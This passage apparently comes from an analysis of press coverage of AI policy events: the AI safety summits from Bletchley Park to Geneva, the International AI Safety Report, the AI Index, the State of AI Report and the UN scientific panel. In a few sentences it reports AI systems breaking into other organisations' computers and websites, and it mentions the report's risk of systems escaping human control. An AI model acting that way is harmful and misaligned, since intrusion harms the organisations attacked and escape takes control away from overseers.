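Xian and colleagues identified spikes in the weekly counts and suggested causes. Articles about companies' technology jumped in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, after Google introduced its Bard chatbot and Microsoft a new version of its Bing search engine. Articles about regulation and security jumped in the week of 7 May, after the White House met the heads of large technology companies. The researchers do not connect any spike with Bletchley Park, although their data continue for 16 days after the summit closed.

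This is weaker evidence against the summit than it looks. The researchers offered their spikes as examples and did not test what caused them. Their search terms were "large language model" and the names of such models, including ChatGPT, so they would have missed an article about the summit that mentioned only "artificial intelligence". About one in eight items in the collection (3,076) came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mostly distribute press releases, and companies promoting a product have little reason to time those releases to a summit.

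The British figures are only weak evidence that the summit drew attention to risk. Regulation and security accounted for 31% of British articles, nearly twice the worldwide share, but the share was 35% in Canada, which hosted no summit, and 22% in Australia. The topic also includes phishing attacks and the European Union's AI Act, and the figures cover the whole period, so they cannot show what happened in a single week.

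A weekly count of British articles would be more informative. Even if nearly all of the 734 British articles on regulation and security appeared in the year after ChatGPT's release, they would average only about 15 a week, so a large peak at the start of November should be easy to see. The researchers offer their data on request.

### The rest of that week

Even a clear peak would be hard to credit to the summit, because so much other AI news came out within four days:

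- On Monday 30 October, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI, and the G7 countries published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced systems. More than 100 organisations and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity.
- On Tuesday 31 October, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released another open letter, in which researchers and campaigners argued that openness would make AI safer.
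- On Wednesday 1 November, the summit opened, Harris gave her speech, and the dictionary publisher Collins named "AI" its word of the year.
- On Thursday 2 November, the summit closed and Sunak interviewed Musk on stage in London. The same day the surviving Beatles released "Now and Then", a song they had finished with the help of software that many news reports described as AI.

The letters, Harris's speech and the Musk interview happened because of the summit, so a measure of its full effect should include them. The song and the dictionary were unrelated to it but would turn up in a search for "AI". The G7 countries had begun work on their code in May and would presumably have published it anyway. The executive order is the hardest to classify, because American officials had spent months on it but may have chosen that Monday so that Harris would have something to present in London.

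Researchers could at least estimate a range for the summit's effect. The low estimate would count only the extra articles that mention the summit or an event it prompted, and the high estimate would count the whole rise in AI-risk coverage above its baseline. If the two were far apart, the executive order would probably account for much of the difference.

A study of medical AI shows how easily the effect of one event in such a week can be attributed to another. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) looks for jumps in the weekly number of discussions about these concerns after a list of dated events. After the executive order, which the study dates to 31 October, the weekly number rose by about 17. That increase then shrank by a little over one a week, and at that rate would have disappeared after about 14 weeks.

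But the summit opened a day later, and weekly figures cannot separate the effects of events so close together. The order is the more likely cause here, because it gave the health department new duties and the summit had little to do with medicine. For AI risk in general, both events are plausible causes.

It is also hard to measure how long any rise in coverage from the summit lasted. On 17 November, about two weeks after the summit, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company was in the headlines for days. If the summit's effect lasted as long as the average COP's, it would overlap with the much greater coverage of Altman's dismissal.

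The later summits have the same problem. Companies release products all year, and the full editions of the International AI Safety Report have come out shortly before a summit.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. Safety was now one of three themes, alongside innovation and inclusion. Ministers met in person, but heads of government joined only by video. The main news was that 16 AI companies had promised to publish, before the next summit, their plans for handling severe risks.

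Swiss officials described the Seoul summit as more modest in scale than Bletchley Park, and wrote that the Bletchley Park and Paris summits had generated considerably more attention. They gave this as an example of the difference that heads of state make. The Swiss papers include no article counts, and three summits are too few to show that leaders were the reason. Seoul may also have drawn less attention because it was the second summit, came less than seven months after the first, and had little open conflict.

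The summit also had to compete for news coverage. The day before it opened, Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a voice that sounded like hers. A film star's dispute with a famous company has much more news value than promises by 16 companies to write documents.

Seoul is therefore the most useful of the four summits for testing the calendar view, because it came closest to being uneventful.

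President Emmanuel Macron renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025. According to UVEK, the summit shifted its focus from risks and safety to using AI in the public interest and presenting France as a centre of innovation. The United States, the European Union, India, Canada and France competed to promise investments running to hundreds of billions.

The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His speech drew reactions around the world, and the United States and Britain then declined to sign the final declaration. Paris had the leaders, conflict and large numbers that Seoul lacked. The Swiss officials thought it had made the whole summit series more important.

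A keyword count would probably overstate how much of this attention went to risk. An article that reports Vance's remark contains the words "AI safety" even if it never mentions a danger. To find out whether Paris drew attention to risk, researchers would have to read a sample of the articles and separate those that discuss a possible harm from those that only quote someone dismissing the subject. Paris may well resemble the G7 summits in the German newspaper study, which increased coverage of the summits themselves far more than coverage of the climate.

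India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, opened the Paris summit with Macron and announced that India would host the next one. The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in a developing country. The earlier summits had drawn few delegates from poorer countries, and India made economic and social development the main focus. One of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

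One of the best-known pictures from New Delhi shows Modi and a row of technology executives on stage, raising their joined hands. Altman and his rival Dario Amodei of Anthropic stood side by side but did not join hands. The picture shows famous people and a conflict that readers can grasp at once, and any newspaper could run it without mentioning the risks of AI.

### A date that keeps moving

| Summit | Opening day | Days since the last one opened | Government guests | Place of risk on the programme |
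|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1 November 2023 | – | Leaders and ministers | All of it |
| Seoul | 21 May 2024 | 202 | Ministers, with leaders by video | One of three themes |
| Paris | 10 February 2025 | 265 | Heads of state and government | Minor |
| New Delhi | 16 February 2026 | 371 | Heads of state and government | One of seven working groups |
| Geneva | 21 June 2027 | 490 | Mainly ministers | Part of one of two priorities |

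The gaps between AI summits average 332 days, close to a year, but each has been longer than the one before, and the longest is more than twice the shortest. The COPs from Glasgow in 2021 to Addis Ababa in 2027 are between 347 and 389 days apart. Their gaps vary by six weeks, while the gaps between AI summits vary by more than nine months.

Only the Paris and New Delhi summits took place at the same time of year. News editors can set aside two weeks every November for climate coverage, but the AI summits have no regular month. The irregular dates make them easier to study in one respect, because a regular seasonal rise in coverage cannot explain peaks in November, May and February.

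The choice of hosts is just as loose. According to UVEK, the previous, current and next hosts settle it among themselves, with no formal process. Switzerland had mentioned its interest in hosting at Bletchley Park and again in Paris. In June 2025 its ministries were still about two million francs short, and officials wrote that Switzerland could not hold the summit unless they found the money by the end of the year. In a later paper they reported enough pledges but were still waiting for India's official confirmation.

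COPs have also had trouble with hosts. Chile withdrew about five weeks before the 2019 conference because of unrest, but the climate convention obliges governments to meet, so Spain held it in Madrid on the dates already set. If Switzerland had failed to find its two million francs, the 2027 AI summit might have moved to another country, slipped by a year or not happened at all.

### The plan for Geneva

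The summit's dates became public in Geneva in early July 2026, when Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister in charge of the summit, was there for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). That gave newsrooms almost a year to prepare, compared with about five months for Bletchley Park.

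The organisers of the Geneva summit seem to have chosen its date mainly to save money. It will run back-to-back with the AI for Good Global Summit, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has organised AI for Good every year since 2017, and the event draws more than 5,000 participants. Swiss officials wanted to share its guests and facilities. But AI for Good exists to promote useful applications of AI, which could give reporters easier stories that week than a debate about risk.

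Cost also explains why Switzerland is inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI. Officials estimated that inviting heads of state would add several million francs for security and protocol, while Geneva could host ministers without special arrangements. The government has set aside about six million francs, which Swiss estimates put at roughly a seventh of what Britain spent on Bletchley Park.

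The officials accepted that leaders would probably attract more attention worldwide. But they thought Switzerland would lose less without them than a large country with a powerful president would, presumably because much of the attention in Paris went to the host. Rösti has defended the choice as a way to have "concrete" discussions, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*.

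The motto of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are using AI for innovation, prosperity and social progress, and developing it reliably and responsibly, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to carry out the plan. Albert Rösti hopes for a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*. He wants companies to write most of the rules themselves and fears that strict regulation would drive them out of Switzerland.

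On 2 October 2026, members of all six groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the Geneva AI summit and to seek verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Their motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support an international network for independent testing.

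On 19 November the government said it was willing to accept the motions but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council still has to vote. The government had recently rejected a separate motion from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues, who wanted the Geneva summit to start work on a legally binding treaty, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The government is therefore willing to discuss standards for extreme risks but not to open treaty negotiations.

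Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician who sponsored the cross-party motions, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had hesitated at first but had since "got an appetite". He has an interest in saying so, but the programme now looks more open to discussing risk than it did when the government presented it in August.

The date of the meeting and recent shocks both seem to have helped. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, several heads of technology companies called for a slowdown in AI development. The Swiss politicians made their demand about three weeks later. Similar alarm reached parliaments in other countries, but the Swiss could attach their demand to a meeting that their own government was about to chair. This resembles Kingdon's account, in which a shock makes officials receptive and advocates need to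 have a proposal ready.

Swiss media also covered the summit more than eight months before it opened. Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* reported on the cross-party call, as did Swissinfo in German and French. The calendar view predicts this kind of early coverage, but so far the examples come mostly from the host country, and coverage of climate conferences also rises most in host countries.

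### Whether AI risk has a recurring date

AI summits are now a recurring diplomatic event, but they do not yet focus on AI risk at regular intervals. Risk filled the programme only in 2023, and by 2025 one of the most prominent speakers treated the subject as out of date. The intervals between summits are also growing. The Geneva summit could give risk a larger place again if the Swiss parliament's wishes are followed, and the United Arab Emirates could shorten the interval by holding its summit in about June 2028.

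The date of the Emirati summit is the easiest evidence to check. The host is already known, which is more notice than Switzerland had before New Delhi. If the organisers announce a date by the end of the Geneva summit and it falls within a few weeks of June 2028, newsrooms could begin to treat the summit as a yearly event. A date in late 2028 would mean that the summit's place in the calendar was still drifting.

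Evidence about coverage will take longer. If a scheduled summit is enough to draw attention to AI risk, newspapers outside Switzerland should write more about the subject in the first three weeks of June 2027 than in ordinary weeks, even if no well-known politician comes to Geneva and nothing alarming has happened that spring. Under those conditions, Geneva could also be usefully compared with Seoul, because both are ministers' meetings. An equal rise in coverage at both would suggest that the series can raise coverage without famous guests, while a smaller rise in Geneva would suggest that the novelty of the early summits has worn off.

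The summit's programme allows a second comparison. Researchers could measure what share of the articles naming each summit describes a particular harm that AI might cause. That share was presumably high for Bletchley Park and low for Paris. If it stays low in Geneva despite the motions, politicians who put risk on the agenda cannot count on newspapers to cover it.

Reporters may also start to follow promises from one summit to the next. Companies agreed in Seoul to publish their plans before Paris, so a reporter in Paris could have asked each of them for its document. Climate reporters do this routinely with national pledges. If reporters check in Geneva what became of the Seoul promises, and in the Emirates what became of the Geneva declaration, they will have begun to treat the summits as what the newsrooms Tuchman studied called continuing news.

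## The International AI Safety Report and annual AI trend reports in the press

The AI summits have changed their subject with each host, but the International AI Safety Report, which the first summit initiated, has covered risk in every edition. Its two full editions came out almost exactly a year apart. Its supporters compare it with the IPCC's reports, and now that there are two editions, the press coverage can be compared. Two other yearly publications, Stanford University's AI Index and the State of AI Report, published by an investor, cover the AI industry as a whole and include some material on risk.

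### Five publications in under two years

| Publication | Date | Contents | Time until the next summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | First survey, by 75 experts | Four days |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Full survey, by 96 experts | 12 days |
| First key update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and their effect on risks | Four months |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | About three months |
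| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Full survey, by more than 100 experts | 13 days |

All three versions of the International AI Safety Report came out within two weeks of a summit. The two full editions were 370 days apart and the Paris and New Delhi summits 371, so the report may have been yearly only because the summits briefly were. The timing of the third full edition should settle this. The Geneva summit opens in June 2027, so publication in about February 2027 would mean that the report has its own schedule, while publication in early June would mean that it still follows the summits.

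The timing also makes the report's effect on coverage harder to measure, because a rise in articles on AI risk in early February 2026 could come from the report or from newsrooms preparing for the New Delhi summit. The two key updates are easier to study because no summit was near.

Keeping the *International AI Safety Report* up to date has been difficult. Work on the first full edition (Bengio, 2025) finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several hard tests, including one of abstract reasoning that many experts had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written.

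By October 2025 the report's team had decided that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). They published a short update on new capabilities that month and a second on safeguards in November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Frequent updates suit officials who need current information, but they may be too minor to interest a newspaper. Even *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview in the AI policy publication Transformer, mentions the October update but not the November one.

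Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. Malfunctions range from false answers to systems that escape human control. The systemic risks are damage to the labour market and to people's ability to make their own decisions. The first full edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the team dropped these to focus on risks from the most advanced systems and leave broader questions to others, including the UN AI panel. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

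### Side by side with the IPCC

Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes the AI report as "inspired by" the IPCC's. The two differ a good deal in how they work:

| | IPCC assessment | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A standing UN body, whose member governments order the reports | An agreement at Bletchley Park, after which the UK government commissioned Bengio |
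| Authors | Volunteer scientists, 234 of them for the 2021 physical science report | More than 30 writers under one chair, with outside advisers and reviewers |
| Governments' role | Nominate authors, agree the outline and approve the summary | Each nominates one adviser, who gives technical feedback |
| Approval of wording | Line by line, by consensus | None; the writers decide |
| Length | Up to thousands of pages for each report | Nearly 300 pages in 2025, about 220 in 2026 |
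| Press operation | A press conference after the approval session, with agreed headline statements | A press release quoting the chair and ministers, plus interviews with the chair |
| Interval | Five to seven years | About a year, with short updates in between |

Governments have much less control over the AI report. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The panel commented on a draft, and the writers used the comments where they thought fit.

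Researchers disagree about whether governments should have a bigger role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for an AI treaty, cites a recommendation to involve policymakers as the IPCC does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, reports that participants thought the IPCC's need for consensus had left it open to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates. They thought an AI body would face similar pressure because AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down risks.

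Reporters can hold ministers to an IPCC report because their governments approved it, but a minister can dismiss the AI report as the work of independent experts and cite its disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it.

The AI report can be written faster and can leave disagreements unresolved. Its interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had a section headed "Differing views".

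The AI report also has no permanent secretariat. The UK government has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international one. The IPCC has had its own secretariat in Geneva for decades and survives changes of government in any one country, but the AI report might end if a British government lost interest.

### The first edition and the DeepSeek week

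The first full edition came out on Wednesday 29 January 2025, in one of the busiest weeks AI news had ever had. Two days earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia had lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors. Bengio's late note mentioned the model, R1, only as evidence that researchers were making AI cheaper to run.

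Several general news outlets still covered the report. The *Guardian* published an explainer on the day of its release, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (Milmo, 2025). Its subheading noted that opinion on the risk of human extinction varied, so expert disagreement appeared at the top of the article.

Another story ran in the Idaho Business Review, as *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*, and, on 4 February, on the insurance trade site Carrier Management (2025). The two versions share whole paragraphs, so both outlets presumably took the story from a news agency. This helps explain how a report can reach an Idaho newspaper that is unlikely to have assigned anyone to it. It also means that ten articles do not necessarily reflect ten editors' independent decisions to send a reporter.

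The encyclopedia entry *International AI Safety Report* lists a Sky News story from 5 February, headlined with a warning from the "Godfather" of AI about an arms race and "superhuman" systems. An arms race was the obvious subject after DeepSeek, and the nickname makes the scientist recognisable to people who don't know his name. An older copy of the entry, on Cliffipedia, adds trade and legal publications such as *Computer Weekly*, *Professional Security Magazine* and Lexology, the last of them on 17 February, after the Paris summit.

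Coverage therefore continued for almost three weeks, but a list of references is a poor basis for counting articles, since encyclopedia editors pick whatever sources they need. The list also cannot show whether DeepSeek drew attention away from the report or helped it by making reporters and readers more interested in AI stories, because the dates fit both explanations.

### The second edition and its many headlines

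The second full edition came out on Tuesday 3 February 2026, and the organisers had prepared publicity for it. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the official press release, quotes Bengio and the British and Indian ministers responsible for AI. Vietnam Investment Review (2026) ran it as an article with a new opening sentence. Bengio also spoke to Transformer before the launch. The *Guardian*'s online explainer is timestamped 5 a.m., which suggests the newspaper had also seen the report in advance.

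Outlets chose very different angles:

- The *Guardian* explainer, Milmo (2026), in *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’*, put two of its seven points in the headline. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* ran the same text.
- The news site Politico concentrated on people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and Spotmedia's *AI chatbots are not our friends* retold its story in Romania.
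- *TIME* magazine led with the United States withholding its support.
- The German technology site heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had existing safety practices as its subject, and called them insufficient.
- Computer Weekly (2026) opened with the "deeply uncertain" trajectory of AI.
- In Kenya, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered a presentation of the report at Daystar University.

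News values explain some of these choices. Editors already knew that deepfakes were a story because, in January, users of the social network X had made sexualised images of real women with its chatbot, Grok, and regulators in several countries had begun investigations. The American angle involved conflict, since Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department had sat on the advisory panel for the first edition, but the United States was the only one of the 30 nominating countries missing from the second.

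A TIME newsletter that day said 30 governments and organisations had "cosigned" the report. The word suggests that governments approve this report as they do an IPCC report, but they don't. It made the American refusal sound more dramatic, so the journalist may have supplied some of the news value. The newsletter still placed the refusal after a longer story about AI in the drugs industry.

The refusal also shows a limit of scoring news value in advance. A week before the launch, outsiders had no sign that a government would refuse to back the report, so scorers would have given the report no point for conflict. In launch week, the report also competed for coverage with SpaceX's announcement on 2 February that it was buying xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

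### Is it an "IPCC for AI" to its readers?

The label describes how the report works rather loosely. How journalists and other readers treat the report is a separate question.

The best-known IPCC launches each produced one lasting message, such as "code red for humanity" in 2021 and twelve years to save the planet in 2018. The six angles the press took on the 2026 AI report, including those in the *Guardian* and *TIME*, have no phrase or number in common. Not every IPCC report produced a slogan, though, and the 2022 emissions report might do no better in this comparison.

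An IPCC report also stays useful to reporters for years because knowledge of the climate changes slowly, whereas the AI report becomes outdated much faster. The seven takeaways included a reassurance that AI could not yet carry out cyberattacks without human help, but by the summer AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. A journalist looking for background in August would have had good reason to prefer a newer source.

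The comparison with the IPCC works better among professionals, who want a reference work and do not need a headline. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, summarised the 2026 edition section by section and recommended it to in-house lawyers. techUK, the British technology trade association, covered it on launch day in *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026) and counted 1,451 references. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026) described it to corporate security managers, but misidentified the publisher as Britain's AI Security Institute, which only houses the secretariat.

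Researchers have not agreed that the International AI Safety Report is AI's equivalent of the IPCC. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first full edition for concentrating on technical ways of reducing risk. Nine months after that edition, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, run its own trials of a consensus process modelled on the IPCC's. That proposal would make little sense if AI researchers already saw the report in that role.

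Bengio seems to want attention from the public as well as from officials. He told Transformer that the media and the public paid too little attention to the danger that companies or politicians might use AI to entrench their power. The report's 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, but the 2026 edition does not, so reporters who relied on the newer edition were less likely to come across the subject.

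### Two reports that describe the industry

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the AI Index. The first edition appeared in late 2017, and since 2023 the Index has come out in April (on the 3rd in 2023, the 15th in 2024 and the 7th in 2025). Each edition contains hundreds of pages of charts on research, investment, laws, education and public opinion. One of the eight chapters in the 2025 edition dealt with "responsible AI", which covers safety, fairness and privacy.

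Journalists mostly use the AI Index for its comparisons between countries. According to the 2025 edition, American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions three. Private investment in AI was $109 billion in the United States, nearly 12 times the Chinese figure. *IEEE Spectrum*, an American engineering magazine, has covered several editions in articles that consist largely of the Index's graphs.

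The Index's most quotable figure on risk is its count of incidents in which AI did harm or nearly did, which reached 233 in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The figure comes from the AI Incident Database, whose editors work mainly from news reports. A rise can therefore mean more harm, more press interest in AI, or both, and a newspaper that prints the figure is partly reporting on press coverage. The same problem affects a passage of the safety report quoted in The Standard, on the substantial rise since 2021 in "media-reported harmful incidents" involving AI-generated content.

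Nathan Benaich, the founder of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, started the State of AI Report in 2018 with Ian Hogarth, another technology investor. In 2023 Hogarth became chair of the British government taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. Benaich has released the report as a long set of free slides every October since 2020.

The firm stands to gain when investors and founders take an interest in AI, and the report advertises its expertise, so readers have reason to be cautious about its assessment of how well the industry is doing. The report has sections on safety, research, industry and politics, and the 2025 edition judged that the debate over existential risk had cooled. It also makes predictions for the following 12 months and grades the previous year's, which gives reporters claims to check.

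Nestor Maslej, who has led the AI Index, was also one of the core writers of the 2026 safety report. If the press treats the two reports differently, their subject and presentation are a more likely cause than their access to evidence.

### Why a ranking travels further

A reporter can write up a ranking quickly because it has a clear result and last year's table provides the comparison. Newspapers can each lead with their own country's place, much as climate conferences get more coverage where domestic politics is involved. They can also print a chart without changing it.

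A synthesis such as the International AI Safety Report takes reporters more work to cover because they have to find the story in it. Its writers hedge on purpose. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. The dilemma is important but hard to fit into a headline.

The trend reports also suit the way the press already covered AI. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, studied eight months of coverage in six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles had an industry product, initiative or announcement as their news peg, the dated event that gives a journalist a reason to run a story now. Industry also supplied more sources than any other group. The trend reports' model counts and investment totals are news about companies too, so editors used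 to covering product launches will recognise them as stories.

That study is from well before ChatGPT, and newer work gives a more mixed picture. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examined the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. It found less hype than earlier critics had described. Reporters in all three countries tended to treat AI's arrival as inevitable but its direction as undecided, and often compared it with nuclear weapons or climate change. These newspapers were already writing about the dangers of AI before the safety report existed.

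The articles on the 2026 safety report are a small and mixed test of whether the press repeats numbers more widely than hedged findings. None of the six headline angles above depends on a statistic, and the only number near a headline is the *Guardian*'s seven, which counts its own takeaways. Some statistics do recur further down in the articles. Heise online and The Standard both report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and the *Guardian* explainer and The Standard both report that people mistook AI-generated text for human writing 77% of the time. The 700 million figure measures AI's popularity and has little to do with danger.

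The explainer also gives a figure of about 490,000 people a week who show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT, which is 0.07% of an estimated 700 million users. The count is much more striking than the percentage, and a small error in the percentage would change the count by tens of thousands.

Some headlines left out hedges that appeared in the articles. The message that chatbots are not our friends has no hedge, but Inside Privacy's summary describes the evidence on companion apps as early and mixed, with some studies linking heavy use to loneliness and others finding the opposite or no effect. The explainer kept much of the uncertainty, and two of its seven points were that AI could not yet carry out fully autonomous cyberattacks and that its effect on jobs remained unclear. *Computer Weekly* opened with the uncertainty, but its readers are IT professionals.

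These articles can show which parts of a synthesis the press repeats, but not whether the AI Index or the State of AI Report gets more coverage. October 2025 allows a fair comparison between the State of AI Report, published on the 9th, and the safety report's first key update, published on the 15th, because the background news was nearly the same and no summit was close. Researchers could count the articles in the same outlets that named each publication in the two weeks after its release, and the share of them that described a possible harm. The State of AI Report probably got more articles in total, since it was longer and better known. If it also got more that discussed harm, people who want the press to cover AI risk might do better to put a chart about it in a popular industry report than to publish another update of their own.

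## The UN scientific panel on AI and its calendar

General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025, requires the UN scientific panel on AI to report each year. It also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, to hear the panel's findings. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, comes out every year only because the governments behind it and the group led by Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, choose to continue it. Formally, the panel and the Dialogue are the closest AI has come to a calendar like the climate convention's.

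### What the resolution fixes

The panel's 40 members serve for three years. They must present their annual report at the Dialogue, which lasts at most two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The UN General Assembly decided that the Dialogue should always take place "in the margins" of another UN meeting, which was AI for Good in Geneva in 2026 and will be a New York forum on science and technology for the UN's development goals in 2027.

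This arrangement saves money and means the UN doesn't have to search for a host, as the AI summits do, but other organisers choose the month. The first Dialogue was in July and the next will be in May, ten months later. If the third returns to a summer event in Geneva, it will come more than a year after the second. Newsrooms can therefore expect a Dialogue every year, but not in the same season.

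Governments could change the whole system after two rounds. The resolution names the meetings that will host the Dialogue only for 2026 and 2027. It also allows the Assembly to reconsider the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital technology in which governments first promised both. That review is due in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

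The panel's funding is also uncertain. The Assembly asked the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. The panel's report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation, as donors, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

### The first nine months

| Date in 2026 | Event |
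|---|---|
| March | First meeting of the panel |
| 1 July | Preliminary report |
| 6–7 July | First Global Dialogue, in Geneva |
| About the start of October | Thematic report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision |
| 22 November | Thematic brief on helping countries build AI skills and testing capacity |
| 23 November | Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, with the panel's second in-person meeting alongside |

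The panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks. The United Nations (2026) said that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027, so the 2026 edition was in effect a trial run.

The United Nations transcript of the launch press conference shows questions from ten outlets, including Reuters, AFP, Al Jazeera, the Italian agency ANSA, and the Canadian and South African public broadcasters. Another was Rappler, the Philippine news site that the panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, runs. Outlets that asked questions did not necessarily publish stories. The Chinese state agency Xinhua published a story on the report, but the fullest accounts came from the UN and from institutions with a professional interest. UN News' *‘The science is here’* listed the findings, Fudan University summarised the report chapter by chapter, and Bengio's institute, Mila, also covered it.

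The launch had several weaknesses as a news event. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the most famous person there, opened by talking about a change to the UN's budget rules and left before the questions. Both chairs spoke by video, Ressa from an airport in Amsterdam. She did offer reporters three short headlines and the striking statistic that the best AI score on a test of 2,500 very hard questions had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

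At least four of the ten reporters asked what governments should do, a question the panel's mandate bars it from answering. Al Jazeera's reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test new models, and noted that the US government had reinstated two Anthropic models the night before. AFP's reporter argued that the IPCC had spent years describing the science and that "it didn't work". Bengio replied that the Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that the political disputes over IPCC summaries showed what happens when science and policy mix.

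That division also meant that reporters got the evidence on 1 July but had to wait until the following week to cover governments' response. Ressa seemed aware of the difficulty. She told the reporters that 40 scientists who have to agree will move towards the centre, and that careful warnings are "quiet by nature". She then asked the reporters to help get the message heard.

The Dialogue had more competition for attention. It took place in Geneva in the same week as AI for Good and a long-running UN forum on the information society. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, covered all three in one article. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the American think tank Brookings, listed it among a series of meetings within about six weeks, starting with a G7 summit at which AI executives sat at the leaders' table. Swissinfo, a general news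 outlet, reported from Geneva that week, but its story was about Switzerland's plans for its own AI summit.

The October report on agents would be the best test of whether the panel can draw coverage by itself, because it was not tied to a meeting. But it appeared soon after Donald Trump and several technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety, which was probably the bigger story. Seven weeks later, the summit in Bridgetown gave reporters an obvious reason to return to agents. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, one of the more detailed press accounts of that summit, cited the panel's brief on capacity but did not mention its report on agents.

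### An extra summit in Barbados

The UN and the government of Barbados held the Bridgetown summit six months before the second Dialogue was due. It was part of neither the Dialogue nor the AI summit series. In Goldberg's podcast interview *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the summit came out of growing concern over incidents in which AI models had broken into websites.

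Gill supported this with a count of speeches at the General Assembly. Leaders from 135 countries mentioned AI there in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. The speeches take place every September, so the date cannot explain why the number nearly tripled. Judging by the calendar alone, leaders had more reason to mention AI in 2025, because the UN formally launched the Global Dialogue that same week. The comparison therefore favours the view that shocks drive official attention, but it is not conclusive, because AI also became more widely used during the year and Gill was promoting a summit when he gave the figures.

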